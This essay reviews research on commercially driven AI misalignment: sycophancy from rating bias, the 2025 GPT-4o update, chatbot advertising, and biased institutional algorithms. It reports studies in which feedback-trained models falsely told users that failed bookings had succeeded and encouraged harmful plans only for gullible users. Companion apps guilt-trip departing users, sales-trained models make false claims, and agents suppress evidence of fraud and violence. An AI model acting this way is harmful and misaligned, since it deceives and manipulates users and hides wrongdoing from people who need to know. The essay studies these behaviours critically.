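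In practice, scores vary among agreeing answers and among corrections. Shapira and colleagues prove that agreement with the false belief grows exactly when the average of e^(β × score) is higher among the agreeing answers than among the corrections. When training is gentle (small β), this amounts to comparing the average scores, but when training is hard (large β), a few exceptional answers can matter more than the average. For example, if every correction scores 0, nine in ten agreeing answers score −0.5 and the tenth scores 2, the agreeing answers score lower on average. At β = 0.5, agreement falls slightly, from 20% to 19.6%, but at β = 2 it rises to 59%.

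The same applies to the raters. Their effect on the reward model depends on the average log-odds with which they choose agreement over correction, so a strong preference in a few comparisons can outweigh a weak one in many. If raters choose agreement 55% of the time in nine comparisons out of ten, but choose the correction 99% of the time in the tenth, the reward model will favour corrections on average. Raters may also prefer whichever answer supports the person asking, whatever side of a debate that person is on, and a politically balanced set of questions won't remove that preference.

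To see how often the condition holds, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions, added a wrong suggestion from the user, and had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers produced more sycophancy on the questions where the reward favoured agreement, and less on the others.

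### How biased are the raters?

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) doubt that people generally reward flattery. They examined three collections of human ratings. In the collection with the clearest bias towards agreement, raters preferred the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, with ties making up the rest. In the collection with the weakest bias, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. Much of the preference for agreement also appeared where the user was right, so agreeing was not sycophantic.

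The collections differed most when the user was wrong. On mistaken claims about morality and relationships, visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 percentage points. Annotators from five countries, rating answers for a project on diverse values, favoured the less agreeable one by 2 points. The developer's choice of raters can therefore determine whether training increases sycophancy. However, the Meta team did not train models on these ratings, and the table above shows why even a small bias may still be harmful.

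Developers also use language models as raters, which can introduce biases of their own. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write scoring instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The team trained a small model on 20 such values, and on their opposites for comparison. After 1,000 steps, models trained on the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposites. The difference was small, and the team had picked values likely to produce one. With 20 values picked at random, the effects went in both directions.

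The largest effect they found required no training. Putting a paragraph describing the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Chatbots that remember their users work with similar information, although the users in this study were synthetic and the questions were designed to invite agreement.

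### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong, so the signal is often useful. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and the company believes the new signal, combined with other changes, weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.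 OpenAI's earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company "focused too much on short-term feedback".

When OpenAI tested the update, it did well on *offline evaluations*, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with misuse, meaning direct harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, a small number of users seemed to like the new version. But some of OpenAI's own expert testers were concerned about its tone and style, and some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though none explicitly flagged sycophancy.

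OpenAI had to decide whether these impressions justified holding back an update with good results. It released the update despite this warning, citing the positive signals from users, and has since called the decision "the wrong call".

The warning was vague, and a company can't stop every release because someone feels uneasy, but the A/B test was a poor way to check whether the concern was justified. It measured users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between answers and their usage, and the training had just started to reward thumbs-up ratings. A model that had learned to please people would do well on this test even if its advice had not improved.

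By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the *system prompt*, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. Both accounts come from OpenAI, and neither gives figures for the A/B test.

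### Models that learn whom to manipulate

Five months before the update, an experiment showed that training on users' ratings could go badly wrong. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with a small Meta model that already behaved safely in almost every case. They had it talk to users simulated by other language models, which gave its answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They then trained it on those ratings and repeated the process several times.

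In one setting, users wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool failed without their seeing it. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk them out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In a therapy setting, users wanted approval for plans involving drugs, theft or violence, and the model learned to encourage those plans.

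At first, every simulated therapy user rewarded this encouragement, which is unrealistic. The researchers then made most users reward good advice, leaving only a small share who could be won over by bad advice. Even when that share was 2%, the model learned to identify those users from what it knew about them and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else suitable advice. The users' descriptions hinted at who was gullible, but the result held without those hints.

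The model learned to treat vulnerable users differently without being told to look for them, because the two groups rewarded different answers and it could get the highest total reward only by giving each group what it rewarded. This selective behaviour was also hard to detect. After training with 2% vulnerable users, the model scored the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, which contained nothing that would trigger the harmful behaviour.

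Two remedies had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples improved the model's test scores but barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data worked better, but in the booking setting it replaced the lies with more attempts to talk users out of booking, which are harder to spot.

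No real people took part, and Williams and colleagues decided in advance what the vulnerable users would reward, so the experiment can't establish how often training on real ratings has this effect. It does show that a developer who relies on average satisfaction and standard tests could miss the effect.

### What companion apps say when users leave

Some apps sell companionship, so the company's income depends directly on how long and how often people talk. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what such apps do when a user says goodbye. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots, and found farewells in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations across three datasets.

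They then had GPT-4o play a user on six apps. It said goodbye to each app 200 times, each time after four exchanges, and two of the researchers judged whether the app's reply was emotionally manipulative, for instance because it made the user feel guilty. The share of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai, an average of 37.4% across these five. The sixth, Flourish, produced none. It is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal commitment to a social purpose, and was the only one of the six that sold no premium extras.

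To test whether these replies work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies from the audit, and people could then leave or continue. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

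| Reply to the goodbye | Extra seconds | Extra messages | Intention to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer first | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says that it exists only for the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

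All five replies kept people chatting longer than the neutral one, but enjoyment did not explain why they stayed. Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, while some of the other replies made people angry enough to argue. In a sample of people who kept writing, 75% repeated that they wanted to leave. Many kept writing out of politeness.

The last column shows a weakness in market pressure. People said they would abandon an app that grabbed or begged, so a company has a reason to remove those replies. The hint kept people longest, yet it made them no more likely to want to quit than a neutral farewell did. A company that tracked only usage and cancellations would learn to keep the hint.

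An extra minute and a half is a small loss for one person on one evening. De Freitas and colleagues tested strangers in a single paid session, so they could not observe how such replies affect someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year. They found that the hint worked as well after 5 minutes of conversation as after 15, which suggests that it doesn't depend on an emotional bond.

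### What flattery does to people's judgment

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested how a model's agreement affects people thinking about a conflict with someone else. Some participants received answers from a sycophantic model and others from a model less inclined to take their side. Those who received the sycophantic answers became less willing to try to repair the conflict. They also became more convinced that they were in the right, according to a summary of the findings in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026).

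The sycophantic answers were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. That may explain the effect, although the researchers examined this only in an exploratory analysis. They measured what people intended to do, so some may have apologised anyway.

In two of the studies, participants also trusted the sycophantic model more, rated its answers as better and said they were more likely to use it again. This is the main reason to doubt that customers will correct the problem themselves. The person on the other side of the quarrel is harmed too, but never rates the answer. Warning users about the flattery may not help much either. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which labels warning of a model's sycophancy changed what people thought of the model but did not reliably reduce its influence on them.

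The most serious reports concern people who came to believe that a chatbot was conscious or took its replies as confirmation of a delusion. *Characterizing delusional spirals through human-LLM chat logs* (Moore and colleagues, 2026) analysed conversations from users who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that chatbots claimed to be sentient much more often in the longer conversations. The claims may have kept people talking, or long conversations may have made the claims more likely. Because everyone in Moore and colleagues' study had reported harm, it can't show how common such harm is among all users.

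### Measurements of models from late 2026

Developers now treat sycophancy as a defect, at least in public. OpenAI's written rules for its models discouraged it even before the GPT-4o update. Tests on recent models suggest that some companies have made real progress in reducing sycophancy and related behaviour.

Huang and colleagues wrote rules for how chatbots should treat people socially. Among other things, a chatbot should not flatter users, defer to mistaken claims, pretend to have human experiences, present itself as a substitute for human relationships or use tricks to prolong a conversation. They then collected 969 opening messages, taken or adapted from real conversations with ChatGPT, and ran 3,147 checks on each model's replies.

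| Model | Released | Checks violated |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 2025 | 67.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 27.2% |
| Claude-Opus-5.5 | September 2026 | 28.6% |
| GPT-6-Astra | September 2026 | 19.2% |
| Grok-4.7 | September 2026 | 13.8% |

The Grok models went from the worst result to the best in 19 months. Their developer, xAI, also made an image editor that let users undress people in photographs, so a company can do well on one kind of harm and badly on another. Claude-Opus-5.5 and GPT-6-Astra beat Grok-4.7 on general tests of ability, which suggests that good social behaviour does not follow from intelligence alone. Giving a model more time to reason before answering also made no difference. The open-weight models from DeepSeek and Alibaba stayed at around 60%.

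These percentages are much higher than one would expect in everyday use, because the researchers chose messages that had caused older models to break the rules. A violation also does not prove harm. Some of the rules concern honesty about being an AI, and the two best models still failed more than half of the checks on whether they said so when a user seemed to treat them as a person.

Huang and colleagues had published the opening messages in May, so developers could have trained their September models on them. To guard against this, the researchers also tested models on 229 longer conversations they had kept private. Grok-4.7 and GPT-6-Astra again did best, but they violated a larger share of the checks (20.1% and 24.0%), partly because each check covered several replies, giving a model more chances to fail.

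Developers can also reduce sycophancy during training. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. In the example of the user with a cold, a penalty of 0.2 would cancel the raters' bias exactly, and the chatbot would agree 20% of the time however strongly it was trained on the raters' preferences. These sycophantic answers are hard to recognise reliably when the user's belief is only implied. The researchers have not tested whether the penalty preserves the other benefits of preference training.

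For personal advice, which often has no correct answer to check against, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained models to consider everyone the advice might affect. The model lists those people, predicts which answers each would find unacceptable, and learns to prefer answers that nobody would veto. In one set of tests, this cut the share of harmful plans that a model endorsed from 34.4% to 3.4%. The method was less effective for ordinary quarrels. When members of a Reddit forum had judged that the user was in the wrong, the model still sided with the user 34.1% of the time, down from 75%. The researchers worked with fairly small open models, and their results don't show whether companies will use the method in their products.

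### Side effect or deliberate choice?

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examines 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments written between July and December 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Some users thought that closing offers such as "Would you like me to..." were there to keep them engaged. One user reported giving the chatbot deliberately bad business ideas and said it supported them all.

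Other users wanted the affirmation, and people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought it out. Noshin and colleagues conclude that removing it entirely may be a mistake. People who post on such a forum are not typical users, and their suspicions can't establish what a company intended. But the study does show that less flattery would not make a chatbot better for everyone in every conversation.

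*Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (Germani and Spitale, 2026) proposes calling models "complacent" and keeping "sycophantic" for people, because a sycophant flatters people for advantage and a model has no such motive. This distinction helps separate three possibilities: developers with good intentions may produce a complacent model by accident, others may exploit its complacency to keep customers, and others may deliberately train models to disagree when disagreement is warranted.

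The GPT-4o episode fits the accidental version best. Mathematically, a small bias in the ratings is enough to produce flattery without anyone planning it. OpenAI also withdrew the update within days, although its trial users had liked it. A company that wanted flattery for its own sake would have had a reason to keep it. But the public had noticed and complained, so the episode is weaker evidence of what a company would do about flattery that nobody objected to.

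The case for a deliberate choice is stronger for companion apps, though still circumstantial. Manipulative replies appeared after only four exchanges, so they seem to be part of the apps' normal behaviour, and Flourish shows that an app can avoid them. But an audit of replies can't show what caused them. Engineers may have instructed the apps to manipulate users, training on engagement may have produced the behaviour, or it may have come from the characters, many of which are created by users on Character.ai.

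Both explanations can also apply to the same product at different times, if a company accidentally trains a chatbot to flatter users and then keeps the flattery to retain them. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* that retention targets and usage-based pricing reward continued use, even when a person would be better off using the chatbot less. Selling advertising inside a chatbot adds to that incentive.

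Internal records could show which of these happened, and lawsuits against OpenAI may make some of them public. The most informative records would show what a company did when it found in tests that a more honest model lost users. In its accounts of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI does not say whether people used ChatGPT less after the flattery stopped.

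## AI advice and persuasion paid for by advertisers and sellers

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot which laptop to buy. Laptop A would be worth $300 more to her than it costs, and laptop B would be worth $200 more. She wants the chatbot to recommend A, but the maker of B is willing to pay for her attention. *Advertising Will Change AI*, an essay from the Canadian law clinic CIPPIC, calls the advertiser "a second customer" and warns that developers may start serving this customer instead of the user.

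The maker of B could buy a labelled advertisement beside the answer. The chatbot would still recommend A, so the woman would lose only if the ad persuaded her. An ad could even help her if it were for a better laptop that the chatbot had missed. The maker of B could instead pay to have the chatbot recommend B. It could also run its own chatbot and train it to maximise sales. Training would reinforce whatever wording sells, which might include a false claim about battery life, without anyone having to decide what the chatbot says about B.

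Sellers can buy influence over a chatbot's advice cheaply if users rarely notice it. Recommending B costs the woman $100. If the chatbot company bears a share *s* of that loss, for example because disappointed users leave, it profits from recommending B whenever the commission is above $100 × *s*. The commission would have to exceed $100 if the company bore the whole loss, but only $12.50 if it bore one eighth, the share in the earlier example of weak market pressure.

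### How ChatGPT's advertising works

On 16 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT, two days after Google said it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app, according to Fortune (2026). The test began in the United States on 9 February. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), logged-in adults see ads if they use the free plan or Go, which costs $8 a month. The more expensive plans have no ads, and free users can opt out if they accept fewer messages a day.

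At launch, OpenAI matched ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their reactions to earlier ads. Someone looking for recipes might see an ad for a meal kit. By August, the system used the current conversation everywhere, but used wider information about the user only in some countries and with some settings, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026) reports that a custom language model infers what the user wants from several messages, runs an auction and places the ads.

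OpenAI promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, that ads are always labelled and visually separate, and that advertisers never see private conversations. The first promise is the most important and the hardest for outsiders to check. In most campaigns, advertisers now pay per click or aim for a particular outcome, so OpenAI earns more when conversations lead to purchases. If OpenAI judged changes to the model partly by revenue, it could end up with a chatbot that steers people towards shopping, even if no advertiser had influenced any answer. There is no public evidence that OpenAI judges changes this way.

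During the test, OpenAI also said it would not show ads to users who said they were under 18 or whom it predicted to be under 18, or near sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health and politics. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had changed its advertising rules four times since March. Allowing some health ads does not necessarily mean that OpenAI dropped its earlier limit, because a health company can be allowed to advertise without its ads appearing beside conversations about illness.

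On 31 August, OpenAI reported that its ads had reached $1 billion in annualised revenue less than 200 days after launch. Channel Insider's *ChatGPT Ads Reach $1 Billion as OpenAI Expands Self-Service Access* explains that this figure projects the current month's revenue over a full year, so OpenAI had not yet collected $1 billion. Tens of thousands of advertisers were using the system, which was available in more than 40 countries.

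ChatGPT's ads were links with small graphics at the bottom of the chat when they launched. In *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, the media entrepreneur John Battelle (2026) called them harmless enough, much like the first ads on Google and Facebook, but he expected the format to change and noted that OpenAI had reserved the right to add new formats and new ways for businesses to interact with users. In August, OpenAI said it would explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with users, and by October it was testing display ads, according to Bonifacic (2026), in *OpenAI is testing more ads in ChatGPT*. Neither step breaks the promise about answers, but an ad that blends into the conversation is harder to keep visibly separate from the advice.

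### Who sees the ads

In an October article for the Brookings Institution, *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026) discussed a large-scale analysis of who sees ads on the free and low-cost plans. They had published a study of ChatGPT's ads in August with Ro Encarnación. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* describes that study's design and findings.

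The researchers created 91 simulated accounts to represent people from different income and racial groups, based on neighbourhood characteristics. They ran 335 prompts in more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, or roughly one ad for every 35 conversations. Retailers and information-sector companies supplied about 57% of the ads. Most ads promoted a company rather than a particular product, and ChatGPT displayed the ads clearly apart from its answers.

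Accounts representing poorer people were more likely to receive ads. Each extra $1,000 of median household income was associated with about 2% lower odds of seeing one (an odds ratio of 0.98). If the pattern holds across the whole income range, an account from a $100,000 neighbourhood has about 36% of the odds of one from a $50,000 neighbourhood (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36), though the published ratio is rounded, so the true figure could be anywhere from 28% to 47%. The researchers found no statistically significant relationship with race, but they cautioned that their sample was too small to be conclusive.

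The researchers could not explain why poorer simulated users saw more ads. Advertisers may have targeted poorer users, or the simulated conversations may have differed in ways that attracted ads. The gap could well be larger among real users, because people with more money can pay for a plan without ads. Seeing more ads is not necessarily harmful, but any harm from them would fall more heavily on people with less money.

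A clear visual separation between ads and answers does not show that the answers were independent of advertisers. To test OpenAI's main promise, researchers would have to compare answers to the same questions when a relevant company was advertising and when it was not.

### Does advertising pay for free access?

More than a billion people use ChatGPT every week. OpenAI argues that the service is expensive to run and that ads help keep a good version free. It also argues that ads can help users find useful products, and that its measures of user trust have stayed strong, although neither announcement gives those figures.

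An economic model in *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) supports part of this case. It describes a single company that chooses how good its chatbot is, how many ads to show and what to charge. In the model, advertising can pay for useful service to people who would get none if everyone had to subscribe. Some users on fully ad-supported plans therefore gain, while those on partly ad-supported or ad-free plans lose.

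People who never see an ad also lose, because ads make the cheaper plan less attractive and so let the company charge more for the ad-free one. For example, suppose a user values an ad-free plan at $30 a month and could instead have a $12 plan that is worth $20 to her. The cheaper plan leaves her $8 better off, so she will pay up to $22 for the ad-free one. If ads reduce the cheaper plan's value to $17, it leaves her only $5 better off, and she will pay up to $25 for the same ad-free service. Ji and colleagues find that a moderate cap on advertising can be best for consumers overall, because it limits this damage while leaving some revenue to fund the service.

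So far, advertising pays for only a small part of free access. Maximilian Kaiser and Christian Schulze estimate that it brings in about $1 a year per free user, while generating that user's answers costs about $5 (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads*). OpenAI's projections for 2030 imply ad revenue of about $40 per free user.

Kaiser and Schulze also found that a visit from a ChatGPT ad in the US brought a shop $0.89 in revenue, compared with $2.45 for a visit from a Google search ad. To match the return shops get from Google, a click on a ChatGPT ad would have to cost about $0.26, but the largest publicly known account paid $1.72. Advertisers may accept a poor return while they experiment, but probably not for long. OpenAI will then have to lower its prices or make each click more valuable. One way to make clicks more valuable is to put ads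 inside the answers, which could make people trust ChatGPT less.

Ads may already be hurting ChatGPT. Kaiser and Schulze followed 1,898 online shops as OpenAI introduced ads country by country, using the European Union, which had no ads until 24 August, for comparison. After ads arrived, ChatGPT sent an estimated 6% to 8% fewer visitors to shops through unpaid links. Some users may have trusted ChatGPT less or used it less, while others may have clicked an ad instead. The visitors who still came through unpaid links bought as often as before. If the decline reflects lost trust, OpenAI has a commercial reason to be careful with ads.

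### Amazon's sponsored search results

Amazon is a precedent for what can happen as an advertising business grows. *To understand the risks posed by AI, follow the money* (O'Reilly, 2024) describes his team's research on Amazon's product search. Shoppers can't inspect millions of products, so they learned to trust the results at the top of the page. Amazon later sold many of those places to advertisers, and shoppers kept clicking on the products shown there. The most-clicked sponsored products were on average 17% more expensive than the alternatives, and Amazon's own algorithms for quality, price and popularity ranked them 33% lower.

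Sellers also had to pay for positions they had previously earned through good products and reputations, and O'Reilly argues that they passed some of the cost on to customers. In the last quarter of 2023, Amazon's advertising sales were 27% higher than a year earlier, while its online sales were 9% higher. O'Reilly objects to ads that almost entirely displace the best unpaid results, but not to all advertising on Amazon, because ads can help a little-known company with a good product find buyers.

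Amazon replied that the research "misrepresents and overstates the limited data it uses". It said that it marks every ad as sponsored, that shoppers see a mix of paid and unpaid results, and that many of its advertising services do not appear in its store. The last point weakens the comparison of growth rates, since some of the extra advertising revenue did not come from search results. The price and ranking figures are averages for the most-clicked ads and do not by themselves show a decline over time. Because the ranking takes popularity into account, it may place a good new product low.

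The comparison with ChatGPT is even weaker. Amazon mixes ads into the list that shoppers came to see, whereas OpenAI puts them below a complete answer. OpenAI also depends much less on advertisers. In August it was on track for more than $40 billion in total annualised revenue, according to SiliconANGLE, and at most about 2.5% of that came from advertising. Most of the rest comes from customers who could switch to a rival.

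However, a chatbot could do more damage in one respect. Someone who asks it for advice may get a single recommendation with a persuasive reason and never learn about the alternatives, whereas a shopper on Amazon can scroll past the sponsored products and compare prices.

### When a sponsor influences the answer

Experiments show that many models will favour a sponsor if the company operating them asks. Wu and colleagues gave 23 leading models a gentle instruction to favour sponsored flights. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), which re-examines the result, reports that most recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. The models were doing what their operator wanted, so this is direct alignment at the user's expense. The experiment does not show that any company has given such an instruction to a chatbot that the public uses.

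*Just Ask for a Table* also reports a simple defence. When the user adds a request for a table, in about 30 tokens (words or parts of words), 12 models stop making the sponsored recommendation. A table probably helps because it puts the prices next to each other. But users have to suspect a problem before they think of asking for one. According to the paper, small choices in how researchers run such an experiment can also greatly change the measured rates, so the general pattern is more reliable than any exact percentage.

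People may not suspect an ad when it is part of a chatbot's answer. *LLMAdBench* (2026) tests how people judge advertising in these answers. Participants choose which of two versions reads more naturally and, separately, which one has the more noticeable ad. A company could easily make its answers read more naturally while making the ads harder to notice, because an ad that fits smoothly into an answer looks more like advice.

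Labelling advertised products helps, but companies have an incentive to do it vaguely. Ji and colleagues cite an experiment in which labelling a product as advertised made people trust the AI less, even though they had asked for that product, because the AI seemed less neutral. A company that labels honestly can lose trust that a competitor with vaguer labels would keep. A law requiring equally clear labels from every company would remove that disadvantage.

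Advertisers may also try to reach AI agents that shop for people. *Ads for Agents* (2026) measures ad-serving MCP servers, which give agents access to online tools and also deliver ads. If such an ad changed what an agent bought, the user might see the purchase but not the ad.

### Models trained to win customers, voters and audiences

A seller that trains a model on sales doesn't have to tell it to favour anything. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether such training also makes models less honest. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from the biographies of political candidates, and social media posts from news articles.

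Another language model, GPT-4o mini, simulated an audience of 20 people with different personalities. Each person read two versions of a message, commented on them and picked one. El and Zou then trained the models in two ways. In *rejection fine-tuning*, a model learned to imitate the version that most of the audience preferred. In *text feedback*, it also learned to predict the audience's comments. The models' instructions told them to stay truthful. After training, GPT-4o compared new messages with their source material and flagged any that misrepresented it.

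The table gives the results for text feedback. The third column is the share of contests each trained model won against its untrained version, so 50% would mean no improvement.

| Setting and problem | Model | Contests won | Messages with the problem, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales: misrepresentation | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
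| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections: disinformation | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media: disinformation | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. In a post about a bombing, it changed the number of deaths from at least 78 to 80. Campaign statements became more populist, and social media posts encouraged harmful behaviour slightly more often. El and Zou measured five problems in each of two models, and nine of the ten rates rose. The exception was disinformation in Llama's social media posts, which fell even though the audience liked the posts more.

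The increases look larger as percentages of the original rates. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose by 188.6%, or about three extra posts in every hundred. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from different training methods. One method raised sales by 6.3 points and misrepresentation by only 5.7%, while another raised sales by 5.9 points and misrepresentation by 14%.

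The link between winning and deceiving is also weaker than the title suggests. Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate but won almost no extra customers, so some of the deception may have come from the additional training rather than from anything the audience rewarded. Comparing these results with those of a model trained on randomly chosen pitches would help test this. El and Zou ran their check for deception three times and got similar results, but this doesn't show how much the rates would vary if they trained the models again.

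A more basic limitation of simulated audiences is that they never receive the watch case, so they can't return it or leave a bad review. Real customers can punish a lie they discover, which should discourage deception in markets where people buy repeatedly and can judge what they bought. The experiment is therefore a better guide to claims that customers can't easily check. Its results also depend on one language model's preferences, although El and Zou found that real people shared some of them. When shown pairs of product descriptions, people preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%. This confirms that the training made the model more persuasive to people, but doesn't show that its false claims were the reason.

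Even with these limits, the experiment is a clear small-scale example of endogenous value misalignment. The simulated seller wanted only sales, and the instructions discouraged lying. The mechanism resembles that of sycophancy, since the training rewarded what people liked and nobody in the audience could check the facts. A company could add a penalty for false claims, but it would have to pay to check them and might lose some sales.

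### Agents that protect a company's profits

A company can also use AI agents for internal work, and an agent that puts the company's profit first may harm people who are neither customers nor users. In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau (2026) tested 16 models as agents for a fictional company whose chief executive had committed crimes. In 105 of 160 simulated runs, the agent suppressed evidence of fraud, and in nearly all of those it also suppressed evidence of violence against an employee. Twelve of the models did this at least once.

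The chief executive intended the harm, so this would be misuse if it happened in a real company. But the agents often justified their actions by citing the company's interests as well as the executive's authority, for instance by describing the evidence as a threat to profits. A human employee given the same order might refuse or call the police.

No crime took place, and some models may have recognised that the situation was a test. Rivasseau used a single scenario and ran each model only ten times, so the totals do not show how often agents would behave this way at work. The differences between models are more informative. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 suppressed the evidence every time, while its newer GPT-5.2 tried to get help for the employee every time. Two Claude models and OpenAI's o3 also never suppressed evidence. But newer models were not always better, as Google's Gemini 3 Pro suppressed it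 in nine runs out of ten. Developers can evidently build agents that refuse such orders, but a company that wants an obedient agent can choose a model that does not refuse.

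## Systems sold to institutions that affect people outside the sale

Companies often use AI systems on people who had no say in the purchase. An insurer may buy software that predicts how long a patient will need nursing care. If the prediction is too short, the patient goes home too early, perhaps without ever learning that the software exists. But the developer's next sale depends on the insurer's opinion, because the insurer is the customer.

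Suppose an insurer is comparing two such programs. For every 100 patients, program A approves too long a stay for five and too short a stay for another five. Program B approves too long a stay for two and too short a stay for twelve. An unnecessarily long stay costs the insurer $5,000, and a stay that ends too early costs it nothing. A's mistakes cost the insurer $25,000 and B's cost $10,000, so the insurer prefers B, even though B makes more mistakes and cuts care short for more than twice as many patients.

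Appeals can change which system the insurer prefers. If every patient sent home too early appeals, and each appeal costs the insurer $3,000, A's mistakes cost it $40,000 in total and B's cost $46,000, so it prefers A. If only one in ten appeals, A's mistakes cost $26,500 and B's cost $13,600, so it prefers B again. These figures are invented, but they show why a developer can learn little about how patients fare from whether the insurer is satisfied.

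The buyer's interests matter too. A hospital generally wants its patients to get better, so it may not know that a system is harming them. But an insurer saves money when it pays for less care, and a landlord earns more when tenants pay higher rent.

### An algorithm that predicted spending instead of illness

US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. These programmes are expensive, so health systems use software to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, this kind of software assesses about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) showed that one widely used product underestimated how much help Black patients needed.

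The researchers could see the algorithm's inputs, what it predicted, the scores it produced and what later happened to the patients, which outsiders rarely can. Their data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients with scores in the top 3% for its programme, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

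The algorithm used a year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs, to predict how much their care would cost the following year. It did not use race. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995. A hospital that checked only the cost predictions would have found almost no bias.

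But spending is a poor measure of illness when some people get less care than others. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost on average $1,801 less a year than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest reasons including transport, the demands of work and childcare, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. Because the algorithm predicted spending, it gave lower scores to people who were just as ill but received less treatment.

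Black patients therefore had to be sicker to qualify. At the score that led to automatic selection, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Diagnoses can depend on how often someone sees a doctor, so the researchers also looked at blood pressure and laboratory tests. Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same scores.

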